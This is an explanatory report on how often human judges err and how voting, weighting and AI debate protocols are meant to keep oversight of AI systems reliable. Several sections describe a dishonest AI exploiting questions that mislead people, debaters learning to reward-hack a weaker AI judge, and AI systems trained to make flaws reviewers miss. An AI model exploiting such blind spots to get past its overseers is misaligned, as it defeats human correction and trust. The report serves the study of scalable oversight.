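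In a study by Xu and colleagues that divided subtasks between people and an AI, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, 18 on Humanity's Last Exam and 10 on factual questions that required a web search. The gain on long texts is poor evidence that people judge small steps better, because people received only 0.5% of those subtasks and the AI did nearly all the rest. The gain on factual questions is more relevant, since people received almost half of the subtasks. Accuracy fell by 42 percentage points on a set of difficult science questions, but the sample included only about 15. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether participants saw the AI's own answers, so anchoring may have affected the results.

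Splitting made no difference to accuracy on three sets of questions about deception, where people had to decide whether someone, in some cases an AI, was acting dishonestly. GPT-5-mini had divided up the topics of the conversations rather than the question of dishonesty. In a conversation about gardening, for example, the subtasks were about gardening advice, not whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. People could have answered every subtask correctly without looking for deception. An overseer who lets an AI divide the work therefore needs someone to compare the subtasks with the original question, as the reviewers did for *FineVerify*.

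## How many errors can repeated judgments and voting remove?

Asking several people the same question and taking the most common answer quickly removes random errors if each person is more likely to be right than wrong. Voting removes few of the errors that people share, so after a few votes these can be almost all of the errors that remain.

### Majority voting when errors are independent

Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question, each has a probability p of being wrong, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two people are wrong, which has a probability of 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are, which has a probability of p³. When p is 2%, the total is about 0.12%. With five people, the majority is wrong if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

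10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵,

or about 0.008%. Voting works less well when individual judgments are poor.

| Error rate of one judge | Majority of three | Majority of five | Votes needed to get below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.12% | 0.008% | 3 |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 5 |
| 20% | 10% | 6% | 13 |
| 30% | 22% | 16% | 31 |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 133 |

The number of votes needed rises steeply as judges get closer to guessing. At an error rate of 45%, it is more than 500.

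If people are more likely to be wrong than right about an item, voting makes the result worse. When 60% of people would get an item wrong, a majority vote of three people is wrong 65% of the time, and a majority vote of 133 people is wrong 99% of the time. This can happen even when average accuracy is good, because people can do well on most items and badly on the ones that matter.

In *EduPanel*, teachers checked an AI judge's scores. If three such teachers judged independently, their results would depend on the rule for combining their verdicts.

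| Rule for rejecting a score | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One judge rejects it | 44% | 10% |
| At least two of three reject it | 41% | 3% |
| At least one of three rejects it | 82% | 27% |

Majority voting lowers the catch rate here because each judge misses more than half of the errors. The same thing happened with the annotators who looked for rare targets. Letting any one judge reject a score catches far more errors but also raises more false alarms. This is still better than asking one judge to be stricter, because the signal detection model predicts that a single judge with a 27% false-alarm rate would catch only about 70% of the errors. The choice of voting rule also mattered in Ought's film-review experiment.

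This arithmetic also assumes that each question has a right answer. For subjective questions, such as whether a comment is toxic, *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, Google Research, 2026) reports that evaluators often need more than ten ratings per item to measure how opinion is divided.

### The floor set by shared errors

Suppose 0.5% of items mislead most people, so each judge has a 90% chance of getting them wrong. On all other items, each judge has a 2% chance of a random error. Each judge's overall error rate is then 2.44%. The table compares this case with one in which judges have the same overall error rate but all their errors are random.

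| Number of votes | All errors random | 0.5% of items mislead most people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.44% | 2.44% |
| 3 | 0.18% | 0.60% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 0.50% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 0.50% |

The misleading items cause less than a fifth of one person's errors but nearly all the errors that remain after five votes. Individual error rates alone can't distinguish the two cases. Checking for disagreement doesn't reliably reveal the problem either, because all five judges would give the same wrong answer on 59% of the misleading items (0.9⁵).

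*Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of votes grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases that each voter is more likely to get wrong than right. If most people are wrong on the same 0.5% of items, adding more votes from the same kind of people will not bring the error rate below about 0.5%.

Researchers often describe shared errors by their correlation, which is 0 when judges' errors are unrelated and 1 when they always make the same ones. If the correlation between any two judges is γ, n votes vary about as much as n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent votes would. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand votes vary about as much as ten independent ones. But the correlation alone doesn't determine how much error will remain however many votes are added. If some items are harder than others but most people still get each one right, errors will be correlated, and more votes will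 keep reducing the error rate, though more slowly.

Adding AI systems as extra voters has the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong at once on 5.1% of the items. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) tested 32 models on three sets of language questions, and their majority vote beat the best single model on only one set. All 32 disagreed with the human reference answer on 50 items in total, far more than independent errors would produce. Some of these items may have been hard for every model, and some of the human answers may have been wrong.

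### Would a second look find the error?

Random errors seem to dominate when people search for something they would recognise. *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people looked for a letter T among Ls turned at different angles. Each person saw 200 displays, half of which contained a T, twice in random order and without feedback after each one. People could reverse a mistaken key press within a second, and the researchers excluded those trials, so most of the remaining misses were probably failures to notice the T.

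In the harder of two experiments, people missed the T in 41% of the 18-letter displays the first time and 36% the second time. If these misses had been independent, people would have missed 15% of the Ts both times (0.41 × 0.36). If the misses had depended entirely on the display, people would have missed 36% both times. They actually missed 20% both times, which is much closer to the result for independent misses. Across both experiments, Wolfe and colleagues estimated that 11 to 30% of misses were repeatable and the rest were random.

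The experiment measures how often one person repeats an error, not how often different people make the same one. No display stood out as one that most people missed, but the study was probably too small to detect such displays reliably. People may also repeat more of their errors when the target is hard to see. Wolfe and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Li and colleagues that used Ts of varying contrast on a mottled background resembling a breast X-ray. More of the misses were repeatable in that experiment, mainly because people missed the same faint Ts again.

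These results support having two people read each medical scan, as is common in Europe. A second reader might catch many of the first reader's random misses, especially if the second doesn't know what the first reported. But the absolute benefit is small when experts rarely miss a clearly visible cancer, and the second reading doubles the work.

Reasoning problems can produce the opposite pattern. Most of the Nairobi students got the abstract card problem and the screening problem wrong. A vote among such students could find the right answer only if their wrong answers varied so much that the right one was still the most common. Asking the same student again would probably not help.

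### Pooling what inspectors find

Inspecting a spreadsheet combines search with reasoning, and inspectors' errors overlap more than they would if they were independent. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), 60 students looked for eight errors planted in a spreadsheet. They caught 63% working alone, then 83% when they reinspected it in 20 groups of three.

If the students had missed errors independently, all three members of a group would have missed the same error 5% of the time (0.37³). The groups missed 17% of the errors, more than three times that rate.

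Across 160 cases (20 groups with eight errors each), the groups lost only one error that a member had already found, though they found no new ones. Poor discussion therefore doesn't explain the gap. Members must have missed many of the same errors while working alone, probably because some errors were harder for everyone. Differences in skill wouldn't cause this overlap if the groups were formed at random, because weak students would end up together only by chance.

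For example, the results would fit if no student could find 16% of the errors and each student had a 75% chance of finding any of the others. In that case, even a very large group could catch at most 84%. The real pattern was less extreme. Groups helped most with the kinds of error that individuals found hardest, so some students must have found errors of those kinds.

Since the groups only pooled what their members had already found, collecting three separate lists would have worked about as well as holding a meeting. An article on software inspection in Communications of the ACM reports a similar finding by Porter and Johnson, that inspection meetings were no more or less effective than individuals working separately. It also cites estimates that one inspector finds 26% or 33% of errors, along with advice to use at least two or three independent inspectors.

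### When a second checker is not independent

Safety engineers have to estimate how often a second person will miss an error that the first person made or missed. The THERP handbook from Sandia National Labs calls full independence between a worker and a checker "most unusual". It gives five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the chance that the second person fails when the first has failed. In the table, p is the second person's basic error rate, and both people's basic rates are 1%.

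| Dependence | Formula | Second person fails if the first has | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 6% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 15% | 0.15% |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 51% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1% |

At moderate dependence, the formula gives (1 + 6 × 0.01)/7, or about 15%. This is the same as assuming that the second person is certain to fail one time in seven and otherwise has their usual error rate. A check that would remove 99% of errors if it were independent therefore removes only about 85%.

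An analyst chooses the level by judgment. The handbook says that dependence increases when two tasks are close together in time or place, or when the two people have similar training and status. An analyst who is unsure between two levels should use the higher one.

The handbook illustrates the levels of dependence with someone checking their own tax return. If they immediately re-add a column in the same order, dependence is high. If they add it in the opposite direction, dependence is low, but a handwritten 3 that looks like an 8 could still mislead them both times. If they wait a day and start again, their arithmetic errors should be independent. Waiting is much less likely to correct a misreading of an ambiguous instruction, because they may well misread it the same way again.

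The handbook's developers based the levels partly on what seemed believable. They had earlier put low dependence about a quarter of the way from independence to certain failure, but decided that this made the gap between zero and low dependence much too large. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) notes that engineers have used the formulas unchanged for more than 40 years, although the handbook recommended updating them. In 2021 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, published a newer model for examining how one failure changes the circumstances of later actions.

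Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate dependence from data, using students who operated a nuclear plant simulator. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100% of the way from independence to certain failure, all above THERP's 14% for moderate dependence. But each estimate rests on only one or two cases in which a student failed both actions.

The researchers also assumed a basic error rate of 0.1%, which seems too low for these students. In one pair of actions, students who failed the first failed the second 53% of the time, so the researchers estimated the dependence at 53%. But students failed the second action 33% of the time overall, and using that as the basic rate would reduce the estimate to about 30%. The study also measured successive actions by the same person, so it provides little evidence about how often a separate checker would repeat an error.

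THERP has another weakness when more than two people check the same work. It assumes that each person's chance of failure depends only on whether the person immediately before them failed. With three moderately dependent people, the chance that all fail is 1% × 15% × 15%, or about 0.02%, and each additional person multiplies it by another 15%. If everyone would make the same error on some items, the real failure rate would eventually stop falling. The THERP handbook acknowledges that ignoring earlier people or tasks is not entirely valid, but considers a more exact method unwarranted because the basic error rates were so uncertain.

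### Giving more weight to better judges

Majority voting counts every judge equally, although some are much more accurate than others. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each judge's reliability without an answer key, from how often judges agree.

Suppose three people answer many yes-or-no questions. Ann agrees with Bob on 59% of them and with Carl on 59%, while Bob and Carl agree on only 52%. If a and b are the probabilities that Ann and Bob are right, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Rearranging gives

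2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

The left side is 0.18 for Ann and Bob, 0.18 for Ann and Carl, and 0.04 for Bob and Carl. Multiplying the two figures that involve Ann and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.18 × 0.18/0.04 = 0.81, so a = 95%. The same calculation puts Bob and Carl at 60% each. (These calculations assume that people are right more often than not, since three people who were usually wrong could agree just as often.)

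Now suppose Ann answers "yes" and the other two answer "no". The probability of getting these three answers is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 if "yes" is right, and 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018 if "no" is right. If "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand, "yes" has an 89% chance of being right, even though it lost the vote. Using these weights gives 95% accuracy on all the questions, compared with 82% for a simple majority.

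With more judges, a computer usually finds the weights by guessing the answers, scoring each judge against those guesses, using the scores to improve the guesses, and repeating. The full model also estimates how often each judge gives each answer when a particular answer is correct, so it can allow for a judge who rarely raises a false alarm but misses many errors.

The benefit is greatest when a few experts work among many people who are guessing. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) analyses a crowd in which a few people are always right and the rest guess at random. If 100 people in a crowd of 10,000 are experts, the majority is wrong about 16% of the time, because wrong guesses sometimes outnumber right ones by more than 100. Given enough items, the Dawid–Skene method can identify the experts and make almost no errors.

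The gain is smaller for more ordinary crowds. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated five expert and seven mediocre annotators, with three labelling each item. The method raised accuracy from 85.4% to 88.7%. In another simulation, where annotators' error rates depended on the correct answer, the gain was 9 to 11 percentage points. Both simulations probably overstate the gain, because simulated annotators don't share misconceptions the way people do.

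The method needs many judgments from each person. With 1,000 questions, the 52% agreement between Bob and Carl would have a margin of error of about 3 points, too large to show that they do better than guessing. Venanzi and colleagues describe a set of almost 100,000 tweets in which 30% of the workers labelled only 15 tweets each. The full model needs especially many judgments because it estimates 90 separate numbers per judge when there are ten possible labels. According to *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014), the full model often overfits small datasets, meaning it treats chance patterns as real differences between judges.

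The method can also fail when judges are good at different things. Gao and Zhou consider a crowd in which half the judges are 80% accurate on common items and guess on rare ones, while the other half do the reverse. The method gives most weight to the judges who know the common items, so it does badly on the rare ones. Majority voting does better because the guesses on each item tend to cancel out, leaving the judges who know the item to decide the result. An overseer looking for rare, serious errors could have this problem if the people best at spotting them are mediocre at everything else.

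Shared errors are the most serious problem. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023) compares the method to a "popularity contest" because it infers each judge's reliability from agreement with the others. Suppose Bob and Carl start submitting answers from the same language model, which is right 60% of the time. Each still agrees with Ann on 59% of the questions, but they now agree with each other on all of them. The same formula then gives estimated accuracies of 100% for Bob and Carl and 59% for Ann. Hidden questions with known answers would expose the mistake, unless the answer key contains the model's errors too.

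## How much human error can an oversight scheme tolerate?

The tolerable error rate depends mainly on how a scheme combines its judgments. If a conclusion depends on 100 judgments all being right, the scheme can tolerate an error in about one judgment in 2,000. If two-thirds of a large body of evidence supports a conclusion, judges can misjudge one item in ten and still almost always reach it, as long as their errors are independent.

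### When every judgment has to be right

Suppose a verdict is right only if 100 judgments are all right, and each has an independent 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. To keep the chance of failure to 5%, the error rate per judgment can be at most about 0.05%, since 0.9995¹⁰⁰ is about 0.95. By the 3/n rule, a judge would have to complete about 6,000 test items with no errors to show that they meet this standard.

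If errors are independent, having five people vote on each step is enough to meet the budget, but three people are too few.

| Judges per step | Error rate per step | Chance that at least one of 100 steps is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2% | 87% |
| Majority of three | 0.12% | 11% |
| Majority of five | 0.008% | 0.8% |

This result may not hold when people make the same errors. If most people get the same 0.5% of items wrong, about 39% of verdicts that depend on 100 judgments will fail, however many people vote on each judgment (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). To keep failures within 5% with those judges, each verdict could depend on at most ten judgments.

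These calculations assume that nobody later notices and corrects an error. There is some evidence from AI agents that errors in long chains of work often go uncorrected. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model read the records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error typically entered about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents recover.

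### False alarms and misses in a chain of steps

In factored evaluation, an argument passes only if every step passes, so a false alarm on any step is enough to reject a sound argument. With 100 steps and a 2% false-alarm rate, 87% of sound arguments fail. An argument with one wrong step passes only if the judges miss that step, so its chance of passing is no higher than their miss rate for it. Adding steps therefore makes a scheme reject more sound arguments without making it accept more flawed ones. In Ought's film-review experiment, a rule that gave each judge something close to a veto likewise rejected most of the true claims along with nearly all of the false ones.

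The chance that a flawed argument passes depends on the judges' miss rate for the flawed step, which may be much higher than their average miss rate. If judges miss 60% of omissions, a 100-step argument whose only flaw is an omission has up to a 60% chance of passing, even if the judges are nearly perfect on the other 99 steps.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses this trade-off for a person who questions an AI about a claim. The person checks one detail at a time, rejects the claim at the first failed check, and accepts it after enough checks have passed. Each extra check makes the person less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one by mistake.

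For example, suppose each check has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing a false claim. A false claim then passes 11 checks at most 4.2% of the time (0.75¹¹). If the person wrongly fails 2% of good answers, a true claim passes all 11 only 80% of the time. Reducing the chance of accepting a false claim to below 1% takes 17 checks, and then only 71% of true claims pass. To keep the chances of accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one both below 5%, the person must wrongly fail fewer than about 0.5% of good answers.

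Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds whatever strategy the AI uses, but it depends on two rates that the proof does not supply: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out a check wrongly. The first rate can be calculated for some tasks. If an organiser checks one randomly chosen requirement out of J in a conference schedule, a schedule with a conflict fails at least one time in J, whatever the AI says about it. Nobody has a comparable figure for questions such as whether an experiment is relevant to an AI system's safety.

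Splitting a review into many checks also leaves a person less effort for each one. Zhang and colleagues show that small checks can still be better than one large check if each is easy enough. However, they assumed the difficulty of the checks in their example, and their simulations involved no people.

### Conclusions that survive wrong steps

Some conclusions hold even if some of the steps behind them are wrong. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) consider whether most studies of a drug find it effective. If two-thirds do, up to a sixth of all the studies could have critical flaws without changing the answer. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) contrast this with a claim that 50 out of 99 papers support a conclusion, where an error in just one of the 50 overturns the majority.

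Human error is much more likely to reverse a majority when the true split is close. If judges misclassify 2% of the papers at random, they get the wrong majority about 35% of the time when the true split is 50 to 49. When the split is 66 to 33, they get it wrong less than one time in 10,000, even if they misclassify 10%.

Those figures assume independent errors, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a measure of sensitivity, ρ, that doesn't require independence. If each step has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. For the two-thirds majority, ρ is 4. In the worst case, a randomly chosen quarter of the supporting studies is wrong every time. Each study is then wrong a quarter of the time but the conclusion is always wrong, so its error rate is four times that of a study.

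The researchers apply ρ to an AI system's estimates, but the same inequality holds for human verdicts. Dividing the failure budget by ρ gives the highest per-step error rate that is safe under any correlation.

| Argument | ρ | Highest error rate per step for a 5% budget |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of 100 steps, all correct | 100 | 0.05% |
| 50 of 99 papers agree | 50 | 0.1% |
| Two-thirds of papers agree | 4 | 1.25% |
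| Chain with exactly one wrong step | 1 | 5% |

A scheme could therefore tolerate more human error by accepting only arguments with a low ρ, but it would then reject some correct arguments, such as mathematical proofs, which depend on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts of an argument and leaving the less exact parts to debate.

### Screening a stream of outputs

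A scheme may also use people to screen an AI system's outputs one at a time. Suppose the system produces 10,000 outputs, 1% of them are bad, and the judges perform like the teachers in *EduPanel*, with a 44% catch rate and a 10% false alarm rate.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| Good outputs | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| All outputs | 1,034 | 8,966 | 10,000 |

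About 96% of the flags are false alarms, and 56 bad outputs pass. Screening reduces the share of bad outputs among those people use from 1% to 0.6%. If judges become less suspicious when errors are rare, more bad outputs will pass.

If a second judge with the same error rates independently reviews the 1,034 flags and can clear them, false alarms fall from 990 to 99, but only 19 of the 44 correct flags remain. The second judge needs better evidence or more expertise than the first to avoid clearing more than half of the correct flags.

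How much error is acceptable depends on what a bad output can do. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are bad and users can tolerate ten of them, judges need to catch 90%. Under the signal detection model, the *EduPanel* experts could do that only by also flagging about 5,500 good outputs. If a single bad output would be a disaster, judges have to catch all 100. Doing that 95% of the time requires a miss rate of at most 0.05%, the same limit as for a chain of 100 steps.

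A much weaker check is enough if one confirmed catch would lead the developer to withdraw the system. With a 44% catch rate, judges have a 94% chance of catching at least one of five bad outputs. But this works only if someone can tell the real catch from the false alarms, and if the judges' misses are independent. If an AI system's bad outputs all share a flaw that people don't recognise, it could produce any number of them without being caught.

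### Asking the same question again

Computer scientists studied how to get reliable results from unreliable answers long before anyone proposed using such answers to oversee AI. In *Computing with Noisy Information* (1994), Feige, Raghavan and colleagues consider procedures that ask a series of yes-or-no questions and sometimes get the wrong answer. The simplest remedy is to repeat each question and take the majority answer. If a procedure has N steps and is allowed to fail with probability at most Q, each step can have an error rate of Q/N, which requires repeating each question a number of times proportional to log(N/Q).

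The number of votes needed per step grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, which is encouraging for long procedures. If each vote has a 2% chance of being wrong and the whole procedure can have at most a 5% chance of failing, five votes per step are enough for 100 steps, and 11 per step are enough for a million.

Some problems need even less repetition. A scheme that checks whether every step of an argument is correct can ask its extra questions mainly about the steps that look doubtful. Feige and colleagues describe a similar method for finding the best of N teams when the better team doesn't always win. Each pair of teams plays one game in the first round, three in the second, five in the third, and so on. The number of pairs halves each round, so the total stays below three games per team, or 177 games for 64 teams.

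No such shortcut exists for deciding whether the number of "yes" answers is even, because a single error changes the result. Finding the majority answer can also require the full logarithmic amount of repetition, because the vote may be close.

All these results assume that errors are independent and that people are more likely than not to answer each question correctly. The chance of a correct answer can vary from question to question, but a question that misleads most people violates the second assumption.

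Voting also needs a fixed set of answers. For open-ended work, such as choosing what to do next, Paul Christiano proposed reliability amplification. Three agents talk, each propose an action, and then vote on which proposals they approve of. He designed it for AI agents, but people could follow the same procedure.

Suppose a group has three agents, each with an independent 1% chance of being unreliable. If two reliable agents can always recognise a good proposal and outvote an unreliable one, the group fails only when at least two agents are unreliable, which happens about 0.03% of the time. But if one persuasive, unreliable agent can win over the others, the group can fail whenever at least one agent is unreliable, which happens about 3% of the time. The group is then about three times as likely to fail as a single agent.

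The proposal also works only if reliable agents can agree. In Christiano's example, a task has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks an answer at random. If agents with different good answers can't tell that the others' answers are good, nothing distinguishes the bad answer, so the failure rate stays at 1%. Like voting, the method assumes that an agent is unlikely to fail on any given question. On a question where most agents would fail, the method makes failure more likely.

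### Debates that need only one human answer

Theorists of AI debate try to reduce the number of human judgments instead of making each one more reliable. In the simplest protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), one AI writes out every step of its work, another points to a step it considers wrong, and a person checks only that step. If the work has 100 steps and the critic can find any real flaw, a person who errs on 2% of questions gives the wrong verdict about 2% of the time. If the same person checked all 100 steps and their errors were independent, they would make at least one error about 87% of the time. The 2% figure assumes that the critic's choice of step doesn't affect the person's error rate.

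Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for people who give different answers to the same question. They treat human judgment as picking a person at random and asking for their opinion. In their example, an AI reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study because of a flaw in the study's method. The AI has to predict what share of people would agree that the study is flawed, say three-quarters. If the critic objects, the question goes to a sample of people, and the AI wins if the share who agree is close to its prediction.

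The procedure's result must not depend too much on small changes in these shares. The protocol measures this dependence with K, the largest factor by which the procedure can multiply a small change in people's answers. K is low if the result is the average of many opinions, and high if it depends on whether an even number of people said "yes". Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest side can win at least 60% of the time, and repetition can raise this rate. They also prove that the number of human judgments grows with K² but not with the length of the work.

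The number of human answers needed could still be enormous in practice. With K = 1, the protocol has to measure public opinion on the disputed step to within about 0.17 percentage points. A pollster would need roughly 350,000 answers to do that, and the constants in the published proof imply about 20 million. The proof shows only that the number doesn't grow with the length of the work, and the researchers did not try to keep it small.

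The protocol also can't correct an error that most people make. If most people would wrongly call a study sound, an AI wins by predicting that answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment is fallible but leave open what happens when people are wrong on some subset of questions.

The critic may also be unable to find a flaw that it knows is there. A dishonest AI could argue that a very large number is prime by splitting all its possible factors into ranges and claiming that each range contains none. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, but if neither AI can find a factor, the critic won't know which range to challenge. Theorists call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

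Brown-Cohen and colleagues address the problem with prover-estimator debate, in which the critic estimates the probability that each part of the argument is true. The defender then has to pick a part where the estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither AI can locate the flaw, the defender can't do this reliably and gains little.

A correct argument is guaranteed to win only if it has a low ρ, because otherwise the critic could defeat it by raising many small doubts. The guarantee holds on average across questions, not for each one. The original proof defined this stability incorrectly, and the researchers corrected the error in a version dated July 2026.

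Li and colleagues provide a guarantee for each individual question. The defender breaks its claim into parts, and the critic either shows that the claim is too sensitive to errors or picks a part at random to examine. If the defender falsely says that two-thirds of papers support a claim, at least a quarter of the papers it cites must be wrong, so a random pick has at least that chance of finding one. The process repeats for the chosen part until a person can judge what remains. With three levels, the chance of reaching a false part is at least 1 in 64, and about 190 debates give a 95% chance of reaching one. Checking everything would take 99³ judgments, or about 970,000.

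That calculation treats every human answer as correct. If people raise false alarms on 2% of the final questions and one failure is enough to reject a claim, a true claim survives all 190 debates only about 2% of the time. Taking a majority vote of five independent people on each question would raise this to 98.5%. A low ρ therefore protects a claim when some of its parts are wrong, but not when a person errs on the one question that decides a debate.

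Zhang and colleagues note that proofs about debate generally treat human judgments as correct by definition. The proofs show that debate can take less human effort to reach the verdict people would reach by judging every step, but that verdict may be wrong.

### Errors in unknown places

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers people who are consistently wrong about some questions. Irving assumes they are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and nobody knows which ones. He changes the rules of debate so that the defender can win only with an argument that doesn't depend on any small set of human answers.

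Under the new rules, the critic can replace human answers with whatever it likes, but only on a fraction ε of questions. It has to choose these questions with a fixed rule that accepts or rejects each possible question. If the defender still wins, its argument would have held up even if people had been wrong on all those questions. Irving concludes that if both AIs have unlimited computing power, the defender can win exactly when such an argument exists.

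The rule would be far too long to write down, because it has to cover every possible question. Irving suggests saving a copy of the critic before the debate and asking it about each question afresh, so that it can't adapt its answers to the debate. Someone would also ask it about a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. But the saved copy might have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving doesn't know how to avoid that. He is also unsure how much of the result holds for AIs with limited computing power.

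How much error a scheme can tolerate depends heavily on the set of questions over which ε is measured. Suppose ε is 1%. If that means 1% of the questions that could come up in one debate, the critic can overrule about one in 100, which is enough to defeat a chain of 100 steps but not a two-thirds majority. If it means 1% of all the questions people might ever face, the critic can overrule all 100 questions in a particular argument, because they are a negligible share of the total, and no argument that relies on human judgment can win.

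Wei Dai made a similar point in a comment on Irving's proposal. He imagined a debate about whether a particular computer program will ever stop, with errors measured across all programs. The critic could overrule every answer relevant to that program and still stay far below the limit. The defender would probably lose unless it could prove the answer without help. Irving replied to another part of the comment but not to this one.

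### Natural questions and chosen questions

Irving distinguishes between the questions people normally receive and those that trained debaters end up asking. People might get 1% of ordinary questions wrong but miss most of the questions in a debate, because debaters may concentrate on an unusual kind of question. If that kind makes up 1% of ordinary questions, people could get every question of that kind wrong and still have an error rate of 1% on an ordinary test.

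Even without any such concentration, a long argument is likely to contain a question that misleads people. If 1% of questions mislead judges, a random set of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one misleading question (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In a debate where a person checks only the disputed step, a dishonest critic needs one such question to defeat a sound argument. A critic that can recognise these questions could win up to 63% of the time, even when judges are right about 99% of questions. A dishonest defender might do better, because it can write many arguments and choose one whose flaw people will miss.

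Debaters first have to discover which questions mislead people, and training may teach them that. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where the judge was a weaker AI system, debaters learned to exploit the judge unless the rules restricted them. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. Human judges have different weaknesses, so the same limits may not work for them.

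A developer can record the questions that trained debaters ask, but it may not know what the natural questions are. Irving stresses that the limit on human error is an assumption in both cases.

### Can anyone measure ε?

Dai also asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can test, but many important questions have no known answers to check people's verdicts against.

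One of the two approaches Irving suggested is to compare an ordinary judge's answers with those of a team of experts with plenty of time, who can be more accurate on some questions. The comparison gives some information about ε, but it requires knowing which questions to test. If a developer sampled 300 questions from its trained debaters and the experts found no errors in the judges' answers, the 3/n rule would put ε below 1% for that kind of question. The developer would have to repeat the test whenever further training changed what the debaters asked, and the test would miss any errors that the experts and judges shared.

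Irving's other suggestion is to set ε as high as the task allows. A higher ε lets the critic overrule more answers, which makes the scheme safer but also rejects more useful work. The developer would raise ε until the AI could no longer make progress on its task, then lower it slightly. Irving admits this option "isn't amazing". People's real error rate could still be higher than the chosen ε.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that a single error rate is too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed, stressed or facing an unfamiliar task, and many of those mistakes are more or less random. Manipulation, however, can push many people towards the same wrong answer. A test of rested judges on ordinary questions would measure neither effect.

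### Errors that survive review

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines what could happen if AI agents do most of the research on whether the next AI system is safe. The paper assumes the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work. Even so, agents trained to win reviewers' approval will tend to make the errors reviewers are least likely to catch.

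Suppose an AI writes 10,000 reports containing 1,000 obvious flaws, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 100 subtle flaws, of which they catch 10%. The reviewers catch 910 of the 1,100, or 83%. If further training cuts the AI's obvious flaws to 50 but leaves all 100 subtle ones, reviewers catch 55 of the 150, or 37%. Training has halved the number of missed flaws, from 190 to 95, but anyone who still relies on the 83% catch rate will greatly underestimate how many remain. Missed flaws become more common only if training also makes the AI better at producing work that looks right but is wrong, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

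Bowkis and colleagues expect some of an AI's errors to be unlike those people make, so reviewers may not think to look for them. In most fields, later experiments would expose these errors, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone discovered the mistake.

People can also go wrong when they combine results that are individually sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that a new AI system isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, they could all be wrong together.

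Suppose each paper has a 20% chance of reaching the wrong conclusion. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰). If they are wrong exactly when the shared theory is wrong, the chance is one in five. A reviewer who checks each paper carefully but accepts the theory cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth.

According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing oversight protocols fall short because they assume that the answers to small questions are easy to combine. Debate, for instance, breaks a claim into a deductive argument, while a safety assessment has to combine many uncertain, correlated findings. Having an agent select a few key papers would leave fewer correlations to work out, but people would then have to trust the agent's choice. They propose testing new protocols on problems that only experts can judge, so that the right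 answers are known. They still think that splitting up a question can help if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody has established how often that is true of safety research.
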